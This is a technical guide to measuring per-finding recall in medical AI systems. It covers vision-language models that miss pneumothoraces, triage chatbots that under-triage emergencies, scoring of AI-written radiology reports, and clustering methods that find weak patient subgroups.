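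*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a Bayesian method for very small combined groups that works with any fairness measure and bounds the uncertainty. But no such method can supply the missing patients. If a group has six cases and the decision is important, the evaluators should publish the raw count next to the modelled estimate and look for more cases.

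## Measuring recall for each finding

Once evaluators have decided on the findings, the patient groups and the number of cases, they can run the system and calculate recall for each finding. The calculation is a single division, and most of the work is in making sure the result means what readers will assume it means.

### The procedure

Evaluators first set the threshold for each finding using separate data, or accept the manufacturer's setting, and keep it unchanged during testing. A system that answers in words has no visible threshold, but the wording of the question can shift its answers in a similar way, so evaluators should keep the wording unchanged too.

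For each finding, they then report the number of positive cases, the number detected, and recall with its confidence interval. They also report the equivalent figures for negative cases and specificity, because recall alone is easy to inflate. A system that answers "yes" to everything has a recall of 1. Cases that the system could not process also belong in the results. If a system cannot process 10 of 50 pneumothorax cases and detects 36 of the other 40, its recall is 0.90 without the unprocessed cases and 0.72 with them.

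The next step is to compare the models with a system that always answers "no". In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) asked several models 11 yes/no questions about the tubes and lines in each of 500 chest X-rays, such as whether a breathing tube was in an abnormal position. The correct answer was "yes" for about 13% of the questions, so always answering "no" would give an accuracy of about 0.87. The last column of the table rescales balanced accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

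| System | Share of "yes" answers | Accuracy | Rescaled balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | about 0.87 | 0 |
| Clef | 2.7% | 0.871 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65% | 0.455 | 0.322 |

Clef's developers started from Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, and trained it to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Clef's accuracy was almost twice that of the original, but no better than always answering "no" would achieve. It never answered "yes" for the five labels with fewer than 20 positive cases, so its recall on each was zero. Yet Clef ranked the X-rays better than Qwen3.8-27B, with an AUROC of 0.812 compared with 0.766. Erickson and Salehi conclude that each label needs its own threshold.

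Finally, radiologists grade the missed cases by severity, ideally without knowing which system missed them. Suppose two systems each miss 10 of 50 pneumothoraces, so both have a recall of 0.80. The first misses only thin rims of air that doctors would have monitored without treating, and the second misses four thin rims and six large collapses that needed a drain. The radiologists should also grade the detected cases, because missing six large collapses is much worse if the test set contains seven of them than if it contains forty.

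### Seven findings and five open models

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) followed much of this procedure with five vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. All five are open, so anyone can download and run them, and small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

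The images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Kale and Bajwa combined two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two labels (present or absent) into 84 cells and sampled 72 images for each. This gave 6,048 questions, with 432 positive and 432 negative cases of every finding, so any constant answer has an accuracy of 0.50. The design also let them compare patient groups, and they found no significant gap by sex or age. They had to drop pneumonia, however, because the collection had only five positive cases among men aged 80 or over.

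| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall accuracy** | 70% | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| **Recall** | | | | |
| Pneumothorax | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Effusion | 79% | 70% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Nodule (a small round spot) | 43% | 54% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Mass | 46% | 62% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 74% | 51% | 12% | 29% |
| Atelectasis | 95% | 63% | 48% | 2% |
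| Infiltration | 60% | 59% | 64% | 40% |

The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "yes" to only 83 of the 6,048 questions and had an accuracy of 0.502, so Kale and Bajwa left it out of the per-finding comparison.

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. By the rule of three, their true recall on such images is probably below 0.7%. A doctor could not have guessed this from their explanations. Neither model's answer expressed any doubt about one X-ray that did show a pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL's answer correctly described the clear space that would appear between the lung and the chest wall, but stated that the image showed no such space. HuatuoGPT-Vision's answer added that the structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted, which a radiologist would also check.

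MedGemma has the opposite problem with atelectasis. It detected 94.7% of the cases, which would look like its best result in a table that reported only recall. But its specificity was only 0.317, so it also gave a positive answer for 68% of the X-rays without atelectasis. In a hospital where 10% of X-rays show atelectasis, about 13% of the model's positive answers would be correct.

The paper's title fits MedGemma better than the two models that missed every pneumothorax, because their overall accuracies of 53% and 52% were too close to chance for anyone to trust. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy but missed 62% of the pneumothoraces. Lingshu missed 33%, although its overall accuracy was almost eight points lower. A hospital choosing between these two as a pneumothorax detector would have picked the wrong one if it relied on overall accuracy. Lingshu raises more false alarms for this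 finding, with a specificity of about 0.86 against 0.95 for MedGemma, but its balanced accuracy is still higher, at 0.77 against 0.66.

### Testing other explanations for the zeros

A recall of exactly zero is suspicious, so Kale and Bajwa tested several ways their method could have caused it. They tried four forms of the question, including a bare question, a request for a one-word answer and an instruction to act as a clinician. Qwen2.5-VL gave no positive answer in 1,728 attempts. When HuatuoGPT-Vision had to answer in one word, its recall rose to 79% for nodules and 69% for effusions, but only to 6% for pneumothorax.

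This comparison shows that HuatuoGPT-Vision could answer "yes" to the question. False alarms rose by about as much as recall, and balanced accuracy barely changed, so the comparison is not evidence that the model could detect nodules.

Shrinking an image can blur the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, but Qwen2.5-VL still detected none of 100 pneumothoraces at the full resolution of 1,024 pixels. Both models also missed all 210 cases in which pneumothorax was the only labelled finding. They correctly recognised the images as chest X-rays and confirmed that ribs were visible, so they were not answering "no" to every question.

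Kale and Bajwa also replaced each X-ray with one from another patient who had the opposite label, and compared the effect with that of small changes in rotation, brightness and compression. A model that relies on the image should change its answer after the swap but not after the small changes. The proportion of answers that changed was higher after the swap by 0.42 for MedGemma and 0.46 for Lingshu, but by only 0.09 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL. Even the two better models therefore often gave the same answer for an X-ray with the finding and one without it.

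Neither model size nor medical training reliably predicted how many pneumothoraces a model would detect. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with 72 billion parameters, detected only 19 of 432 (4.4%), although it did much better on cardiomegaly. MedGemma's recall rose from 38% with 4 billion parameters to 57% with 27 billion. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but one detected most of the pneumothoraces and the other detected none.

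The labels were a more serious concern. Software had extracted them from written reports, and some X-rays labelled as pneumothorax were taken after doctors had drained the air, with the tube still in place. A "no" for such an image may be correct. MedGemma reported a drain in 54% of 150 cases labelled positive.

Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists had outlined every pneumothorax. They again used 432 positive and 432 negative images and divided the positives into thirds by the size of the outlined area.

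| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Recall, smallest third | Recall, largest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 86% | 25% | 85% | 83% |
| MedGemma-4B | 47% | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL still had zero recall on SIIM-ACR, even for the 144 largest pneumothoraces, so the evidence that they miss this finding is very strong. The exact recall of the other two models depends heavily on who labelled the images. Lingshu's was 19 points higher than on ChestX-ray14, plausibly because some of its earlier "misses" were drained lungs or wrong labels. SIIM-ACR has labels only for pneumothorax, so the results for the other six findings still depend on ChestX-ray14's noisier labels.

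### Traces of the finding inside the models

A model can miss a finding because its internal calculations contain no information about it, or because the information never affects the answer. To investigate, Kale and Bajwa first looked at the probabilities behind the answers. For X-rays with a pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of 2.6%, well below the threshold and the lowest for any of the seven findings. When they ranked the X-rays by how strongly Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" over "no", the AUROC was 0.586, only slightly better than chance.

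They then trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the label from the numbers in each model's last layer before the answer. On SIIM-ACR, the probe had an AUROC of 0.716 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, compared with 0.851 for Lingshu and 0.891 for MedGemma. On ChestX-ray14, they ran the probe on every layer. The signal in Qwen2.5-VL was strongest in the first layer and weakened towards the output, whereas in Lingshu it was strongest in the late layers.

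Kale and Bajwa say the failing models contain the finding but that it is "suppressed at the output", and suggest that developers might be able to fix the output without improving the model's perception. The evidence for suppression is mixed. As they acknowledge, a probe can find information that the model itself never uses. The probe had also partly been detecting drainage tubes. On ChestX-ray14 cases without a visible drain, its AUROC dropped from 0.786 to 0.598 for Lingshu and to below 0.5 for the two failing models. Kale and Bajwa consider SIIM-ACR free of this problem because radiologists had confirmed each pneumothorax, but a patient with a confirmed pneumothorax can also have a drain. Even if the signal is genuine, it is weaker than in the models that work, so a fix at the output would probably recover only some of the missed cases.

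### Larger and newer models

All of these models are well below the strongest ones of late 2026, for which little recall data on single findings has been published. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine leading models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4, with yes/no questions about five types of medical image. Across all types, the models detected 83% to 89% of the abnormalities. They also reported an abnormality in 9% to 31% of the healthy images, so their typical error is more like MedGemma's false alarms than Qwen2.5-VL's constant "no".

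For pneumothorax alone, the Gemini 4 model detected 69% of 42 cases from SIIM-ACR and missed about three in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from 54% to 81%, because there were so few cases.

The same paper gives a clearer example of a good overall score hiding a missed finding. Gurram trained a small model, MedScope-4B, and scored it on the main test with a measure that rewards correct answers and penalises errors according to their assumed clinical harm. MedScope-4B scored 0.732, and the best of the nine leading models scored 0.565. But on a new set of images, MedScope-4B detected none of 48 pneumothoraces, answering "no" each time with a probability close to 1.

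Gurram traced the failure to the training data. Of about 7,000 chest X-ray examples in the first stage of training, only 54 were questions about pneumothorax, and the correct answer to 80% of those was "no". The positive examples came from just four images. After the first stage, the model detected 40% of the pneumothoraces at full resolution, but after the third it detected none. The validation set, which Gurram used to decide whether each stage had helped, contained no pneumothorax, so the decline did not affect the validation score.

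He then retrained the model on 150 additional patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without. In new patients, the retrained model detected 53 of 100 pneumothoraces and raised false alarms for 5 of 100 healthy patients. Its score on the main test was 0.018 lower than the original model's, a difference well within chance. A reader could not have told from the main score alone that the original model detected no pneumothoraces and the retrained one detected about half.

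Some benchmarks leave out a finding altogether. In *CheXpercept*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether 2,100 chest X-rays showed one of seven abnormalities. GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 84.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.0%. Two thirds of the images showed the abnormality in question, so always answering "yes" would score 66.7%. MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 66.8% by answering "yes" to almost everything. The accuracy on healthy images implies a pooled recall of about 85% for GPT-5.4 and about 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the seven abnormalities don't include pneumothorax, because the benchmark depends on software that outlines abnormalities, and Choi and colleagues considered none reliable enough for pneumothorax. Evaluations can easily leave out an urgent finding like this because it is hard to label.

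Other results for current models don't include a threshold, so they don't show how many critical cases a model would miss. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-6 model had an AUROC of 0.88 for critical findings on head CT scans and 0.76 for abnormalities on chest CT scans.

### Four commercial tools in Danish hospitals

Hospitals mostly buy specialised products, not general models. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarises a study in the society's journal in which Louis Plesner and colleagues tested four such products. The team ran the tools on 2,040 consecutive adult chest X-rays from four Danish hospitals, using the manufacturers' thresholds, and compared the results with the reports of 72 radiologists.

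| Finding | Cases | Recall of the four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease (for example pneumonia) | 393 | 72% to 91% |
| Pneumothorax | 78 | 63% to 90% |
| Effusion | 365 | 62% to 95% |

The tool with the lowest recall for pneumothorax missed about 29 cases, and the one with the highest missed about 8. The confidence intervals for their recall, roughly 52% to 73% and 81% to 95%, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The tools' recall was broadly similar to the radiologists', but the tools raised more false alarms. When a tool reported a pneumothorax, it was right in 56% to 86% of cases, compared with 96% for the radiologists. All four tools mistook a skin fold in one bedside X-ray for a pneumothorax.

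The tools performed worse on smaller findings and on X-rays that showed several findings at once. The threshold also explains part of the difference between tools. One manufacturer offered two settings, and in one patient with a very faint pneumothorax at the top of the lung, only that tool, at its more sensitive setting, detected it. Another tool did not check front-to-back X-rays for effusions, so the researchers could test it for that finding on only 1,564 of the images. Its recall for effusion therefore does not cover most of the patients who were too ill to stand.

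The products have probably changed since 2023, so the ranges are more useful as evidence that tools differ than as a guide to any current product. A hospital also cannot rank newer tools by comparing their results with these. For example, BriefCase's recall of 94.2% for pneumothorax is higher than that of any of the four tools, but it was measured on an enriched test set, whose cases may have been easier.

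### Scores for AI-written reports

Some systems write a complete radiology report instead of answering yes or no. Researchers compare the system's report with a radiologist's report on the same images and usually summarize the comparison in one score. Early scores such as BLEU count shared words and phrases, while later ones compare lists of findings. Both average over the content of the report, usually weighting every part equally.

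Suppose a radiologist's report contains six findings, including a pneumothorax and a healed rib fracture. One AI report leaves out the pneumothorax and another leaves out the fracture. Each contains five of the six findings, so a score that counts findings equally gives both 0.83.

Several newer scores use a language model to judge how serious each error is. GREEN counts clinically significant errors in six categories. CRIMSON weights abnormal findings by their significance and takes the patient's situation into account, but it ignores statements that something is normal. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) includes those as well. It splits both reports into single findings, matches the ones that describe the same thing, and places each in one of four classes: critical, urgent, notable or routine. Its main result is the number of non-routine errors per report. In the example,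 the report without the pneumothorax has one such error, and the one without the healed fracture most likely has none. If a doctor ordered a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lung, leaving out the statement that there is no clot counts as a critical error.

Corbière and colleagues tested whether such scores rank reports as radiologists do. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They used chest X-ray reports from ReXVal and chest and abdominal CT reports from MetricEval-BodyCT, their own test set.

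| Test set and errors counted | RadMatch | CRIMSON | Between radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

GREEN reached 0.63 on ReXVal. Counting only significant errors brings the score closer to radiologists' judgments of what matters. On the CT reports, RadMatch's count of significant errors had a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists' count of significant errors, compared with 0.38 for its count of all errors.

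However, radiologists agree much less about which errors are significant than about how many errors there are. Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors that were all meant to be significant, yet radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. When radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 94% of the errors it had counted but kept only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings. Such a score therefore reflects one view of severity, and a hospital should compare it with its own doctors' views.

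AI-written reports also need to be compared with a report that is the same for every patient. Corbière and colleagues used one that describes every patient as normal. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital chest X-rays, this fixed report contained 2.53 significant errors on average, compared with 2.08 for the best AI model. Only three of the ten chest X-ray models were clearly better than the fixed report on that collection. For CT, 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset were significantly worse than the fixed report, because the models reported more false findings than real ones. One model, Merlin, reported that the patient's womb had been removed in 86% of the cases where the radiologist had described a prostate.

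An average of 2.08 significant errors still doesn't show which findings the model misses. The best models conveyed about half of the significant findings on MIMIC-CXR, and the findings they missed could include few of the pneumothoraces or most of them. RadMatch stores a record for each finding, so researchers could group the records by type and calculate recall for pneumothorax separately. These records may be RadMatch's main advantage, because the same language model agreed with radiologists about as well when asked for the number of significant errors in one step.

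### Emergencies that chatbots miss

Health chatbots need the same check when they give triage advice, which is advice on how urgently a person should see a doctor. Here an emergency takes the place of a dangerous finding, and a miss is advice to wait, which triage studies call under-triage. Recall on emergencies is the share of true emergencies in which the chatbot advises emergency care.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion of the symptoms. Three doctors had independently decided how urgent each case was, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for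 the General Public Fall Short*.

ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in only 48% of the emergencies. It recognised classic ones such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 65% of the non-urgent cases. Its advice was much better for the two levels of urgency in between, so an average over all four would have hidden the errors at both ends.

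The 960 answers provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the 16 versions of each case are not independent. The cases were also written as a stress test, and real patients may describe their symptoms differently or answer follow-up questions. The product's recall on emergencies is still worth measuring because people with symptoms will ask it what to do, even though OpenAI says it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

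As with the pneumothoraces, the explanation did not always match the decision. Digital Health Insights reports that ChatGPT Health sometimes described the dangerous signs correctly but then advised waiting a day or two. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found something similar in psychiatric cases. Whenever a chatbot under-triaged an emergency, it advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. It often noted the patient's severe deterioration but justified the lower urgency by citing the absence of suicidal intent or violence. An evaluator who gave credit for mentioning the warning signs would have counted many of these answers as successes.

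Newer chatbots do better in some tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 150 answers, including 50 to high-risk cases.

| Chatbot | Acceptable advice, all cases | Acceptable advice, high-risk cases | High-risk cases under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
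| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 72% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 62% | 22% |

All three chatbots did worse on the high-risk cases than overall, and the gap was largest for the one with the lowest overall result. ChatGPT-5.5 missed emergencies in 4 of 50 cases (8%), but the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%, so its true miss rate could be small or about one in five.

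In triage tests, the most useful constant answer to compare models with is often "go to the emergency department". *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89.1% for six models. Half of its 50 cases required immediate emergency care, so always giving that answer would have an accuracy of 50% and a recall of 100% for emergencies. The models were more accurate, but no model can beat the constant answer on recall. Evaluators therefore also have to report how many people without an emergency a chatbot sends to hospital.

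Results from real use are harder to interpret because studies divide by different totals. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, and no study reported serious harm that it attributed to the tools. The 17.2% is 151 of 877 assessments of all kinds, not just emergencies, so it does not give recall on emergencies. If a tool under-triages 50 of 1,000 patients and 60 of the 1,000 have an emergency, its recall on emergencies could be anything from 17% to 100%. The lowest rate is not comparable with the highest because it came from a study that counted under-triage only if it could cause harm.

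A service can collect the numbers it needs to measure recall if its staff check the system's decisions. Noora Health runs a WhatsApp service for families of mothers and newborns in India, where nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month. A language model extracts the symptoms from each message, and fixed rules written with clinicians determine whether they amount to an emergency. According to *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), the system has flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages as emergencies, with an over-escalation rate of 17.8% and no increase in missed emergencies. The nurses can mark false alarms and missed emergencies. Recall calculated from these marks will be too high if the nurses overlook emergencies that the system missed or don't mark them.

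## Finding weak groups of cases within a single finding

Recall for a single finding is also an average. A pneumothorax can be a large collapse or a thin rim of air, and the patient may or may not already have a chest drain. Suppose that 80% of the pneumothoraces in a test set come with a drain, and that a system detects 95% of those but only half of the rest. Its recall for pneumothorax is 0.86, and a table with one recall per finding would not show that the system misses half of the cases without a drain.

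*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. Hidden stratification occurs when one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and a system handles some of them worse than others. A shorter version by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues appeared in 2019. Epidemiologists already knew of a similar problem with diagnostic tests, called the spectrum effect.

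### Why some kinds of case do worse

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four reasons a model may do poorly on a group of cases: the cases may be rare, poorly labeled, subtle in appearance, or missing a misleading cue that the model has learned to rely on. They looked for these effects in three collections of X-rays.

| Task | Measure | Overall | A strong group | A weak group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
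| Pneumothorax | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 (with a chest drain) | 0.77 (without a drain) |
| Any abnormality in a limb | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal implants) | 0.76 (worn joints) |
| Hip fracture | Recall | 0.981 | 1.000 (moderately displaced) | 0.900 (subtle) |

To study rarity on its own, the researchers used CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photos in 20 classes, each with five subclasses. They trained a model to predict only the 20 classes. When they removed three quarters of the mountain photos from the training data, accuracy on mountains dropped from 90% to 71%. Accuracy on the whole class of outdoor scenes dropped only from 87% to 82%, because mountains made up a fifth of it.

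Poor labels had a similar effect. When the researchers put the mountain photos back but gave a quarter of them a wrong class, accuracy on mountains was 73%. The limb X-rays are a real example. Their labels, "normal" or "abnormal", came from radiologists' routine work. A radiologist's re-reading of the images showed that the original labels had marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal but only 60% of the worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter to the patient, and for the same reason they think the weak result for worn joints is unlikely to matter clinically.

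The limb X-rays also show that rarity alone doesn't determine how well a model detects a finding. The model did best on metal, which is bright and has sharp edges, even though metal was the rarest of the three abnormalities studied and worn joints the most common. Subtle appearance probably explains much of the shortfall in hip fractures too. The model missed about 4 of the 38 subtle fractures, but 38 cases are too few for a precise estimate of recall, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 96%.

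The pneumothorax result is the most worrying. Most of the pneumothorax X-rays in the ChestX-ray14 collection show a chest drain, so a model trained on them can score well by detecting the drain. The patients without a drain are the ones who still need a diagnosis, and for them the model's AUROC was 0.77. At a threshold that gave false alarms on half of the negative X-rays, the model detected 99% of the cases with a drain and 85% of those without.

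These figures aren't quite consistent. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. If every AUROC were calculated with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91 rather than 0.87. Some of the calculations probably used different sets of images, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is still much too large to dismiss.

### Labelling subtypes in advance

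Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to search for weak groups. In the first, radiologists list the subtypes that might matter, such as small, large, drained and undrained pneumothoraces, and label each positive case in the test set accordingly. Evaluators then calculate recall for each subtype. They don't need to relabel the training data, which is usually many times larger than the test set.

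This method produces groups with a clear meaning, and a professional body could standardise the list so that hospitals can compare products. But it can't reveal a weakness in a group that nobody thought to list. It also takes a lot of radiologists' time, and a new treatment or device can make the list out of date.

### Reviewing errors by eye

A radiologist can instead look through the system's errors for something they have in common. One radiologist found the drain problem this way, when he reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained so that the team could compare the two groups. This comparison is essential because a feature that is common among the misses may be just as common among the detected cases.

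Reviewers can discover unexpected problems this way, but only if they can see the pattern, and they will often overlook rare patterns. If a system misses 100 of 500 cases, including all five cases of some dangerous subtype, those five make up only 5% of the images under review.

### Clustering the model's internal representations

Software can also identify candidate groups. An image classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, just before it produces an answer. Images that the classifier processes in similar ways have similar lists. For each finding, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the positive cases by applying k-means to these lists, a standard method that divides the images into *k* clusters around *k* central points. They tried two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they selected the two clusters whose error rates differed most,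 considering only clusters of more than 100 images. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart.

For pneumothorax, the method worked without any labels for drains. Only 17% of the cases in the cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and worn joints 12% and 8%, although the model performed very differently on these two abnormalities.

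This failure is to be expected, because clustering can separate only images that the network represents differently. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine produced the image. If such a difference causes errors, the clusters may not reflect it. Clusters also come without names, so someone has to look at the images in each one and work out what they share.

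### Fifteen clusters in a cardiomegaly model

These difficulties are worth accepting mainly because hospitals record only some of the traits that affect performance. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes this point about medical imaging in general. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, using CheXpert Plus, one of the best-documented collections of chest X-rays. They trained a model to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and evaluated it on 22,281 images. Its accuracy was 0.87, its specificity 0.94 and its recall 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the images showed cardiomegaly, so a model that always answered "no" would have had an accuracy of about 0.85.

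The researchers first compared 17 recorded groups, defined by traits such as sex, age, race, body mass index (BMI), X-ray projection and other findings. Recall ranged from 0.39 to 0.60. The lowest value, for X-rays that also showed a pneumothorax, had a margin of error of ±0.25. Among groups with a margin of ±0.10 or less, recall ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. Recall was 0.48 for men and 0.46 for women.

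They then looked for groups automatically with a simplified version of a method called DOMINO:

1. CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions, converts each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a standard statistical method shortens the list.
2. The software adds the cardiomegaly model's own predicted probabilities for that X-ray.
3. It fits 15 overlapping clusters to a separate validation set, without using the correct answers.
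4. It assigns each test image to a cluster, and the researchers calculate recall, specificity and accuracy for each cluster.

The clusters contained between 223 and 4,354 images, and their recall ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. The table gives six of the 15. The figures after ± are half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

| Cluster | What its images had in common | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
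|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | High scores from the model | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| A10 | High scores, back-to-front projection, pacemakers | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A13 | Side views | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| A6 | Unexplained | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| A14 | Tubes and other devices, otherwise unexplained | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| A0 | Men, high BMI | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

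Accuracy would have been a poor way to find this weak group. The model's accuracy on A14 is 0.91, above its overall accuracy, but it missed 85% of the enlarged hearts in the group.

After correction for multiple tests, 7 of the 15 clusters and 6 of the 17 recorded groups had significantly different recall from all other images. Clustering revealed larger differences than the recorded groups did, but the proportion that were significant was only a little higher.

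### How the clusters got their descriptions

To describe a cluster, Bissoto and colleagues compared how common each recorded trait was inside and outside it. They kept a trait if the difference was statistically significant and reasonably large, for example 50% of images inside the cluster and 35% outside. The clusters were most strongly associated with how the image was taken, especially whether it was a front or side view and the direction of the beam. Sex was mildly associated with five clusters, and only three of 12 other findings were significantly associated with any cluster.

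This method can use only recorded traits. A4 and A14 had similar descriptions, but recall was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. A6 had no strong association with any trait. Its images may share a kind of heart disease or a way of positioning the patient that isn't in the records, or they may share nothing that a doctor would recognise. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that an expert should examine the images in such clusters, and that a hospital can meanwhile send similar cases to a radiologist.

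The choice of software also affects which groups are found. When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which is trained on medical images and text, recall ranged from 0.09 to 0.96, almost as before, but four of the 15 groups were now associated with lung disease, compared with none for CLIP, and one consisted mainly of older patients. It seems wise to run more than one version and treat every cluster as tentative.

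Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on groups they created. They added a hospital tag to some X-rays, bright vertical lines to others, and both to a third group, and left the rest unmarked. They made the marks more common in images with cardiomegaly so that the model would learn to rely on them. The clusters separated all four groups. This confirms that the method can work, though marks like these are probably much easier to separate than real differences between patients.

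### When the model's predictions help to form the clusters

The range from 0.10 to 0.98 probably exaggerates how much the model's performance varies between kinds of patient. Suppose an evaluator divides a test set into images a system classifies as positive and images it classifies as negative. The system has detected every true case in the first group and missed every true case in the second, so recall is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. This would happen with any system that makes both kinds of error, even if it worked equally well for every kind of patient.

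Bissoto and colleagues' clusters depend partly on the model's predictions, so they are a step towards this division. A5 is very close to the first group. The model called nearly all of its images positive, which explains the recall of 0.98 and the specificity of 0.02. For the same reason, its low accuracy of 0.61 is close to the share of its images that show cardiomegaly. The overall results imply that about 58% of the model's positive calls were correct. A5 therefore shows little more than that the model's positive calls are often wrong, which a hospital would already know from the model's PPV.

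The researchers can adjust how much weight the predictions get in the clustering. In an earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tried a wide range of weights. As the weight increased, the gap between the best and worst clusters grew, but eventually the images within a cluster became much less alike. They chose a weight just below the point where this similarity dropped sharply. They also applied the method to photographs of skin lesions and found a cluster with an accuracy of only 5%. It contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, so most of its errors must have been false alarms, and the method may simply have grouped them together.

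The method limits the problem by clustering without the correct answers and by fitting the clusters on different images from the ones tested, so the clusters are not just collections of test errors. But each cluster is still defined partly by how high or low its scores are. One remedy is to form the clusters from the images alone and see how much of the gap remains. Another is to compare images with similar scores. If cardiomegaly is present in 40% of the A14 images with a score near 0.2, but in only 20% of other images with that score, the model underestimates the risk in that cluster.

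### Checking a description before acting on it

Even a real weakness can be described wrongly. Bissoto and colleagues propose that doctors could manually review men with a high BMI and older patients, because recall was 0.10 in A0 and 0.17 in the BiomedCLIP cluster, respectively. But their table of recorded groups gives little support for this. Recall was 0.47 for patients with a BMI above 40, the same as for everyone, and 0.45 for patients over 60. Most older patients were evidently not in the weak cluster, so something other than age must distinguish those who were. A rule based on age would create much extra work and still miss any younger patients with the same problem.

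Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied this kind of mistake with everyday photos. Fifteen participants saw groups of images from DOMINO, a similar method called PLANESPOT, or a random selection of the model's errors. They described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers tested each description on a new sample of photos that matched it. Participants were right more often with the two clustering methods than with random errors. But a description that fitted more of the images in a group was no more likely to be right, and different people often described the same group differently. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse, but they should test their descriptions in the same way, on new images with enough positive cases.

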